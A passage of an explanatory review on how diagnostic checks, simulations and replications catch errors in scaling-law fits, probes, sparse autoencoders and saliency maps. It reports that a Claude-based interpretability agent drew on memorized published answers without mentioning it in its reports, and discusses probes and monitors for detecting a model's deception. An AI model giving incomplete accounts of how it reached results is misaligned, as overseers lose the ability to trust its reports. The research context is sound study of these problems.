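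METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. If so, a line fitted to older models would underestimate the performance of the next ones. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

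## What each diagnostic check detects and misses

Researchers can test a fit for most of these failures before relying on it, but a check can miss a broken fit or flag a sound one.

### The error rates of a check

A check's detection rate d is the share of broken fits that set off an alarm. Its false-alarm rate a is the share of sound fits that do. If p is the probability that a fit is broken, then after the fit passes the check that probability becomes

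p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a))

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) evaluates a program that runs 18 quick checks on a neural network before training, including whether the output for one example depends on other examples in the batch. Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into healthy models. The program detected 78% of the bugs in 191 models from families not used to develop it, compared with 40% for an older set of checks and 48% for a tool that monitors training.

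Suppose 20% of new fits are broken and the program raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound ones (both numbers are invented). With a detection rate of 78%, a pass lowers the probability of a broken fit from 20% to 5.5%, and an alarm raises it to 80%.

The detection rate depends heavily on which bugs are used to measure it. Gwardys also examined 28 real bugs from Stack Overflow, and only 3 were of a kind that a test before training could find. At a detection rate of 3/28, passing the test lowers the probability of a bug only from 20% to 19%.

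Running more checks helps if they miss different failures. In the example, passing a second, independent check with the same error rates lowers the probability that the fit has failed to 1.3%. If the second check misses exactly the same failures as the first, the probability stays at 5.5%. More checks also produce more false alarms. Seven independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one alarm for 30% of sound fits, so an alarm is a reason to investigate the fit before deciding whether to discard it.

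*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) pairs two checks for AI agents that analyze a dataset and report how strongly it supports a claim. The first tests whether the agent consistently supports the claim on the real data, and the second tests whether its answers differ between real data and noise. Each check detects failures that the other misses. For example, an agent that always answers yes passes the first check but fails the second.

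### The randomization test for saliency maps

Image recognition had a predecessor to the random baselines used for probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so people often judged maps by how plausible they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that plausibility is a poor guide, since some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

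"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The other compares maps from a network trained on the real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network has learned.

Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel changes the output, passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the pixel values. Randomization preserved the outline of a bird but not the signs, so the maps looked similar when signs were ignored and unrelated when they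 were included.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the failure of guided backpropagation may have been a false alarm. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map highlights it, and a random network's map may too. They built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both objects. This was true of both plain gradients and guided backpropagation.

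One such task is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the network's weights. But the evidence is a set of example pictures and doesn't show that the method works on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld add that a test both methods pass gives no reason to prefer either.

The test can also pass a useless map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a common measure of similarity between two maps A and B. It contains the factor

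(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and so is the similarity, almost. The test counts this as an excellent result, so a method can improve its score by adding noise.

A faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized, because if the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no upper layers can make the lake matter. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the effect on the classifier, and guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients. Several of them had a stake in the question because they had developed another method that does poorly on the randomization test, but the argument about noise holds regardless. Binder and colleagues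 accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map, but not as a way to rank methods.

### Simulate and recover

A simulation supplies the ground truth that real data lack. For a scaling law, it has four steps:

1. Choose true values for E, A, B, α and β.
2. Compute the losses they imply for the model sizes and token counts of the real training runs, and add a realistic amount of noise.
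3. Run the complete fitting program on these losses, with the same starting points, tolerances and filters as for the real data.
4. Repeat this for many sets of true values, and compare the estimates, error bars and forecasts with the truth.

Fitting synthetic data generated from known parameters would probably have revealed that the optimizer stopped early in the Chinchilla fit, because the fitted parameters would have stayed near their starting values whatever the true values were. It would not have caught the rounding error in β, because β was rounded after the fit.

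A researcher can also test a probe with a planted signal, by giving real activations random labels and adding a fixed vector to every example labeled 1. Suppose the activations are normally distributed along that vector's direction, and the shift equals one standard deviation. Projecting onto that direction then separates the classes with an AUROC of Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. A probe with plenty of training data should do at least as well on held-out examples. If it scores 0.55, the code has a bug or there are too few examples. Without the added vector, it should score about 0.5.

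*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes a formal check for Bayesian methods, which return many plausible parameter values, called posterior draws, instead of a single estimate. The researcher draws a true value from the prior, the distribution of values considered plausible before seeing any data. They then simulate data from that value, run the fit, and count how many posterior draws fall below the true value. With 99 draws, the count should be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 over many repetitions. If the posterior is too narrow, the counts pile up near 0 and 99.

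This check will pass a program that ignores the data and returns random draws from the prior, because the true value came from the same distribution. Modrák and colleagues catch this failure by also ranking the likelihood, which is how probable each parameter value makes the simulated data. The true value usually makes the data more probable than a random draw from the prior does, so its likelihood ranks high too often and the program fails the check.

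If a model fails a check on simulated data, the fault could be in the simulator, the model's code or the fitting algorithm, and the check doesn't identify which. A model can also pass even though real data don't follow it. For example, fitting a scaling formula to data simulated from that formula can recover its parameters perfectly, even if the formula is wrong for language models.

The researcher also has to decide how close a result must be to the known answer to pass, preferably in advance. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, planted known preferences in a synthetic population and fixed its thresholds before training. To pass, the model had to rank seven criteria with a correlation of at least 0.85 with the true ranking and get the top three right. The threshold for finding hidden groups of people was much looser, at 0.25 on a scale where chance is 0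 and perfect agreement is 1, so passing it would be weak evidence that the groups were right.

### Planted failures and perfect oracles

Researchers can test a check by running it on a fit they broke on purpose (a planted failure) and on a perfect fit (an oracle). The planted failure shows whether the check can detect a failure, and the oracle shows whether the check gives a perfect fit its best score.

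*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used both. The shuffled decoder was a planted failure. Like the sae-probes and interpretability scores, ordinary sparse probing missed it (0.858 before the shuffle, 0.857 after). A second planted failure had random weights and about the same number of active latents as the working SAE. It scored lower than the working SAE on all six tests, but it still reached 0.744 in sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5. Someone who saw only that score might think the SAE had learned something.

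Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) can detect a ruined SAE but can't be trusted to find the best one, which shows why a check needs both controls. Its score fell from 0.208 to about zero for each planted failure, but it also ranked the perfect SAE below some trained ones. The evidence that Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) detects failures is weaker. Chanin counts the drop in its score from 0.046 to 0.004 as a detection, but the working SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over only three runs.

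A completely shuffled decoder is a much larger fault than most real ones. Shuffling only 5%, 10% and 20% of the directions would show how small a fault the check can detect. Similarly, a team could loosen an optimizer's tolerance step by step and see when its convergence check first flags a problem.

### Refitting a probe after an ablation

To test whether a model uses the information a probe has found, researchers often remove the probe's direction from every activation, as Fein and colleagues did with a reward model's length bias. This is called an ablation. If the model then does worse at its task, they conclude that it used the information. Otherwise, they conclude that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information.

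*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a model stores a fact y twice, so that the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. The ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first entry and doesn't change if it uses the second. The activation still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

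Jiang then trained small models on three tasks, including counting open brackets and tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, even though the refitted probe was as accurate as before.

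A stronger test repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang allowed up to 100 directions to be removed from a 128-dimensional space. On the other two tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

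Jiang concludes that the models depend on the information, but the study itself argues that a drop in performance supports this only if the information is gone. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before that happened. One model lost almost all of its performance on the odd-or-even task while a refitted probe was still 86% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The clearest evidence for Jiang's conclusion comes from Mamba-2, an alternative to the transformer. Its probes fell nearly to chance on both tasks, and the model lost at least 97% of its performance. In one run of the older Mamba design, linear probes could no longer recover the answer, but the model still solved the task.

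This is a single study of mostly tiny models, and the method removes only information that a linear probe can read. Its warning that an ablation can leave the information in place needs less evidence than its positive findings, because one successful refit is enough to prove it.

Refitting a probe can also mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always equal. Jayabahu compared a probe refitted on one version of the prompt with a frozen probe from another version. Both were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit, compared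 with 0.986 for the frozen probe.

Someone who refitted the probe for each prompt might conclude that the prompt had reversed the model's representation of the truth, when the difference came from the probe. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from frozen and refitted probes side by side and, where possible, training on both kinds of conversation so that the two labels differ. This again requires labeled examples of deception.

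### Stating the quantity and the intervention

An ablation and a refitted probe measure different quantities, and confusion arises when researchers don't specify which one a claim is about. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state with each claim the quantity it concerns, the intervention that would measure it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't rule out.

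Held-out probe accuracy is evidence that a model's refusal of harmful requests can be decoded from a layer. Showing that the layer affects refusal requires changing its activations and measuring how often the model refuses. Claiming that one particular prompt would have led to a refusal if the activations had been different also requires assumptions about what stays the same. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) adds that restoring a component's activation may repair the damage from an ablation in the same prompt, but that this doesn't show the activation would have the same effect in a different prompt.

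Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This estimate is rough because they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, and because the annotators' ratings of their own confidence agreed barely more than they would by chance.

Some researchers judge a method pragmatically, by its success on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success carries over to new situations only if the tasks rule out explanations that would fail there. The pragmatic standard seems sufficient for a monitor tested on fresh data from its actual use, since the monitor's detection rate is what matters. A claim that a model has no hidden deceptive goal needs more evidence than success on tasks. Wording the claim precisely doesn't supply that evidence, and Joshi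 and colleagues concede that guarantees about what would have happened in a single case are exceptionally hard to obtain.

### Comparing the checks

The first table matches seven checks to the six points where a fit can fail. "Partly" means a check catches only some of the failures at that point. The ratings are judgments based on documented cases and on how each check works, not measured detection rates.

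| Check | Inputs | Optimizer | Objective | Equally good solutions | Score | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input inspection | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Solver comparison | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Repeated seeds | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Random baselines | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Known-truth simulation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
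| Shifted test data | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Downstream use | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The second table gives examples and costs. The last column refers to the evidence for the kind of failure under "Can catch".

| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input inspection | A duplicated start-of-text token (Yen) | Activations from one block too early (Jiang) | Minutes | Single study |
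| Solver comparison | An early stop (Besiroglu and colleagues) | Bias from fitting a parabola (Czech and colleagues) | Low for probes and scaling laws, high for large networks | Several studies |
| Repeated seeds | Latents that other runs lack (Paulo and Belrose) | Feature absorption in every run (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues) | One training run per seed | Several studies |
| Random baselines | A score that random directions also reach (Yen) | A probe that reads prompt style (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | Low for random directions, higher for retrained SAEs | Several studies |
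| Known-truth simulation | Good reconstructions without the true features (Korznikov and colleagues) | Real data that don't follow the simulated model (Modrák and colleagues) | Building a realistic simulator | Several studies |
| Shifted test data | Probes that miss harmful prompts from new sources (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | A template shared by all topics (*Rift*) | New labeled data or larger training runs | Several studies |
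| Downstream use | An accurate judge whose policy collapses (Lai and colleagues) | Lost accuracy on question types nobody tested (Lamparth and colleagues) | Training a policy or a large model | Single study |

Known-truth simulation can detect failures at the most points, but its results apply to the real data only to the extent that the simulator resembles that data. Testing in downstream use can reveal harm from a failure at any point, but it takes a lot of resources and usually doesn't identify the cause.

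### An order of use

A sensible order starts with cheap checks and with errors that would make later results meaningless:

1. Write down the claim, the quantity that would support it and the result that would refute it.
2. Print some inputs, and check that related examples are on the same side of the data split.
3. Fit again with stricter tolerances or a second solver. For a large network, look for parts that have stopped learning, such as dead latents.
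4. Run the whole pipeline on simulated data, including a planted failure and, if possible, a perfect solution.
5. Compare the real score with random baselines and with simple features such as word count.
6. Repeat the training with several seeds.
7. Test the fit on shifted data that nobody has used for any earlier decision.
8. Try the intended use on a small scale.

Which check deserves the most effort depends on the purpose. Testing on shifted data matters most for a deception monitor, while comparing seeds and running simulations matter more for a claim about which features a model has. For a scaling forecast, the best shifted data are the largest training runs the budget allows, left out of the fit.

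Some failed checks should stop an analysis, while others only need to be reported. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a method for reading concepts from a model's neurons, requires nine checks before the method is used on a new model. Two compare the results with chance, and if either fails, the results should not be interpreted. The other seven measure how much the results depend on factors such as prompt length, and researchers report them as limits on use. By the same logic, a duplicated token or an unfinished fit should stop the analysis, while moderate variation between seeds should be reported with the result.

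After any repair, the researcher should repeat the later checks. When Yen removed the duplicated token, the procedure selected a different layer, so any check on the old layer would have been out of date.

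## How failures have been found, and what replication requires

Researchers can run all of these checks on their own fits, but outsiders found several of the best-documented failures after publication by examining a plot, a table or a formula.

### Errors in a plot and a table

The Chinchilla team did not release its losses or its fitting code. *Chinchilla Scaling* recovered the data from the team's scatter plot, a vector graphic that stored each point's position and color as numbers. The plot's vertical axis had no tick marks, so the replicators had to assume that each label was centered on its value.

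The replicators could tell from the recovered data that the published formula fitted badly. To learn why, they also needed the unrounded β from the paper's source file and an explanation of the early stop from one of the paper's lead authors.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy using only a published table of 50 models' sizes and dimensions, such as width and number of layers. They used a standard formula to calculate each model's number of parameters from its dimensions. The result differed from the published size for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Counting five weight matrices in each attention layer instead of the usual four reproduced 44 of the 50 published sizes, so the Chinchilla team probably used a different counting rule.

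This discrepancy turned out to be almost harmless. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling law with each set of sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. If every size is too large by the same factor c, the fit can compensate exactly by changing A:

A/N^α = (A·c^α)/(cN)^α

An error of a fixed amount does more damage because it changes the parameter counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. The smallest model has 42 million parameters. When the team added or subtracted up to 40 million from the counts, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out the embedding parameters, a common choice, has a similar effect.

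### The Gated SAE correction

The sparsity penalty in a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes its reconstructions too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose the activation is 1 and a single latent reconstructs it as f. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that computes separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. The penalty affects only the first computation.

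To show that Gated SAEs don't shrink, the team measured a bias γ. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error, so γ is 1 without shrinkage and below 1 with it. The first version of the paper calculated it as

γ = √( E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖²) )

where E stands for the average over activations. In an online comment, the researcher Sam Marks tried this formula on a single number, with x = 1 and x̂ = 0.5. Doubling the reconstruction makes it perfect, so γ has to be 0.5. The formula gives √(0.25/0.75), or 0.58.

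The authors agreed that the formula was wrong, but finding the right one took several exchanges. The paper's definition of γ also contained a mistake, and the first replacements that Marks and one of the authors suggested were solutions to the mistaken definition. The final correction is

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

which gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The authors corrected both equations, added an explanatory footnote and redrew the plot. Gated SAEs still had a γ close to 1, while standard SAEs were still below it.

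The conclusion still held because the two formulas nearly agree when γ is close to 1. The old formula gives 0.905 when the true value is 0.90, and 0.73 when it is 0.70. It never gives a value below the true one, so it made the shrinkage of standard SAEs look slightly milder than it was and, if anything, understated the advantage of the new design.

Some teams found their own errors, as Yen did with the duplicated token, Anthropic with ghost gradients and METR with its penalty on β². Outsiders caught the Chinchilla and Gated SAE errors because the papers included a detailed plot, unusually narrow error bars or an explicit formula. Papers that report less give readers less to check, so the known cases are a biased sample, and a paper with no known errors may only have reported too little for anyone to find them.

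### What papers leave out

*(Mis)Fitting* counts how many of 51 papers on scaling laws report the details that a replication would need:

| Detail | Papers |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| How the models were trained | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

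The survey then tested whether such details matter by refitting scaling laws to the recovered Chinchilla runs, another group's runs, and new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Using one learning rate for all models, instead of tuning it for each, changed the results greatly. The range of the data also affected the results. Above 10²² operations, the estimated best number of tokens per parameter was below 18 when the fit used only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when it used only runs with at least 22. Using a common approximation for compute had no visible effect.

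In one of these experiments, the team started the optimizer at the published Chinchilla values and it ended up with nearly the same values, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replicator who started from the published values could easily have confirmed them by mistake.

The survey *(Mis)Fitting* proposes a four-part checklist covering the formula, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting procedure. Its items include how the researchers counted parameters, where the optimizer started and whether they dropped any runs. *(Mis)Fitting* warns that following its recommendations can't guarantee a good fit, and it does not test whether the checklist reduces errors.

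The Chinchilla paper would have done well on the fitting part of the checklist. According to the survey, it reports its optimizer, objective, settings and starting points. But the checklist has no item on whether the loss is summed or averaged, and that choice caused the early stop. The analysis code would have shown which was used, but the survey lists the code as unavailable.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) audited 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It defines data leakage as training a model on data that would not normally be available in practice or that may contain test examples, so the definition includes some cases in which no test example reached the model.

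The audit puts the share of papers with leakage at 57% in one passage and 65% in another. Its detailed counts support the higher figure, with 15 papers that had leakage throughout, 5 that had it in some parts and 27 where it was "likely". But a paper could count as "likely" just because its test data were online before the model's training ended. The reviewers established leakage in only 20 papers, or 28%. In a separate experiment, adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by about 0.08 to 0.11.

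Even more of the papers, 53, gave too little information to identify the exact language model. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech detector that used "GPT-4" and tried it with three models from the GPT-4 line. It caught 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. A replication of such a paper may fail only because it uses a different model version.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and retesting

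Replication can mean running the original code again, writing new code from the description, or testing the claim on new data.

Running the original code shows whether it produces the published number. This can expose a lost file, an undocumented manual step or a copying error. Rerunning it with a different seed also tests for underspecification. But a rerun repeats every bug in the code. The Chinchilla optimizer would stop early again, and Yen's code would insert the extra token again.

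Reimplementing a method can expose coding errors and choices that the paper didn't mention. But when the results differ, either version could be wrong. With ghost gradients, the error was in some of the independent implementations, which counted the decoder's offset twice. Reimplementation also can't reveal a flaw in the method itself. For example, a correct reimplementation of Approach 2 still fits a parabola to a curve that isn't a parabola.

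A replication that agrees with the original result is weaker evidence against a bug if the two share code. Suppose 20% of published fits contain a bug, and an independent reimplementation agrees with 90% of the correct results and, by coincidence, 5% of the wrong ones. Agreement then lowers the probability of a bug from 20% to 1.4%. If the replicators reuse the original data-preparation code, and half of all bugs are in that code, agreement lowers the probability only to 12%. If they rerun all of the original code, the probability stays at 20%.

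Several studies of the Chinchilla fit that followed *Chinchilla Scaling* are useful reanalyses but not fully independent confirmations, because they reuse its data or code. *(Mis)Fitting* analyzed the losses that *Chinchilla Scaling* had recovered from the plot, as did Czech and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues used its fitting code.

New data can expose a shortcut or a leak in the original dataset, as happened when probes for malicious prompts were tested on prompts from other sources. But a failure on new data is harder to interpret because the conditions have changed too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how networks learn group operations, which generalize operations such as addition. A third study concluded that both were partly right and that differences in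 method had made their results incomparable.

### Proposed reforms and the evidence for them

Releasing the data behind a fit is the reform with the clearest benefit in known cases. If the loss for every run had been released, others could have checked the Chinchilla formula in an afternoon, without reconstructing the data from colored dots in a figure. For probes, releasing activations also takes little storage. Yen's 852 activations take up about 6 megabytes at two bytes per number. The 500 million activations used to train one of Korznikov's SAEs on Gemma-2-2B would take up 2.3 terabytes, so a team might release the text, the exact model version and the code instead. Releasing only the activations would also hide any mistake made before the model computed them, such as a duplicated token.

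Direct measurements support using several seeds, such as the finding that two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The benefit of correcting for multiple comparisons follows from arithmetic, since the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that this correction was enough to fix the false positives in the dead salmon study, but it won't solve a deeper problem in interpretability, that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

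The evidence for preregistration, which means fixing the analysis and the criterion for success in advance, comes mostly from other sciences. Méloux and colleagues describe how psychology adopted it, along with larger samples, after many published findings failed to replicate. They also cite a neuroscience study in which research groups given the same data and question reached different results. Researchers using fitted tools have at least as much freedom, since they can choose the layer, token, dataset and threshold, so preregistration would plausibly help here too. Yen gave up a claim because of a preset criterion for the random baselines, which is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how many false findings preregistration would prevent.

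Publishing null results helps correct a selection bias that no correction within a single paper can remove. If 20 teams each test a useless method at the 5% level, on average one will get a significant result. If only that team publishes, readers don't see the other 19 results.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for null results, replications and criticism of published work, with guidelines that users can revise. Much of this discussion now takes place in chat servers and social media threads that are hard to search and may disappear. The Gated SAE correction supports their argument that comments can work as review. They also want software that tracks which claims depend on which and sends a warning when an assumption turns out to be false. Such warnings would have helped the many studies that reused the Chinchilla formula.

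The platform is untested, however, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active users it doesn't yet have. Their precedents are reporting rules for gene-expression experiments, a system for grading medical evidence and a coding standard for safety-critical software. These show that a field can agree on standards, but not that the same approach would detect a probe that has learned the wrong thing.

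### Replication by AI agents

AI agents could do much of this work at low cost. Lan and colleagues suggest having them run the code from papers and trace claims to the evidence, while people check the results. But someone first has to find out whether the agents do good research, and the obvious test is whether they reach the same conclusions as published studies.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that this test can mislead. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and gave it six tasks from earlier studies of circuits, which are groups of model components that together produce a behavior. In one task, the language model being studied should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent was given the components involved and had to work out what each one did by designing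 and running its own experiments. Another model then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

The agent seemed to do well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step. The test gave the agent no credit for forming hypotheses and checking them on new prompts.

Some of the published explanations were also questionable. One study described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

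Claude had also memorized at least one of the answers. When asked directly, it could list the components of the Mary-and-John circuit and their functions without running any experiments. It never mentioned this knowledge during the analysis, and its explanations usually avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports would probably not have noticed the memorization. For another task, it could guess an explanation close to the published one.

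To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed their results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once the noise parameter α was above 0.7, so the agent did not rely on memory alone. Below that, the noise made little difference, either because the agent could still detect the pattern in the noisy results or because it filled the gaps from memory. Newer models are better at research, but their training data probably also includes more of the published answers.

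Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't rely on a published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped every pair of heads in five of the tasks and scored each grouping by whether heads were more interchangeable within groups than between them. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published ones scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

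The measure doesn't test whether the descriptions are right, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and misdescribe every group. Part of the evidence for the measure is also circular, because the team checked whether it gives higher scores to groupings closer to the published ones (the rank correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.74). A more direct test would plant errors in the code of unpublished studies, or use networks built to contain a known mechanism, because the answers would be certain and no model could have memorized them.
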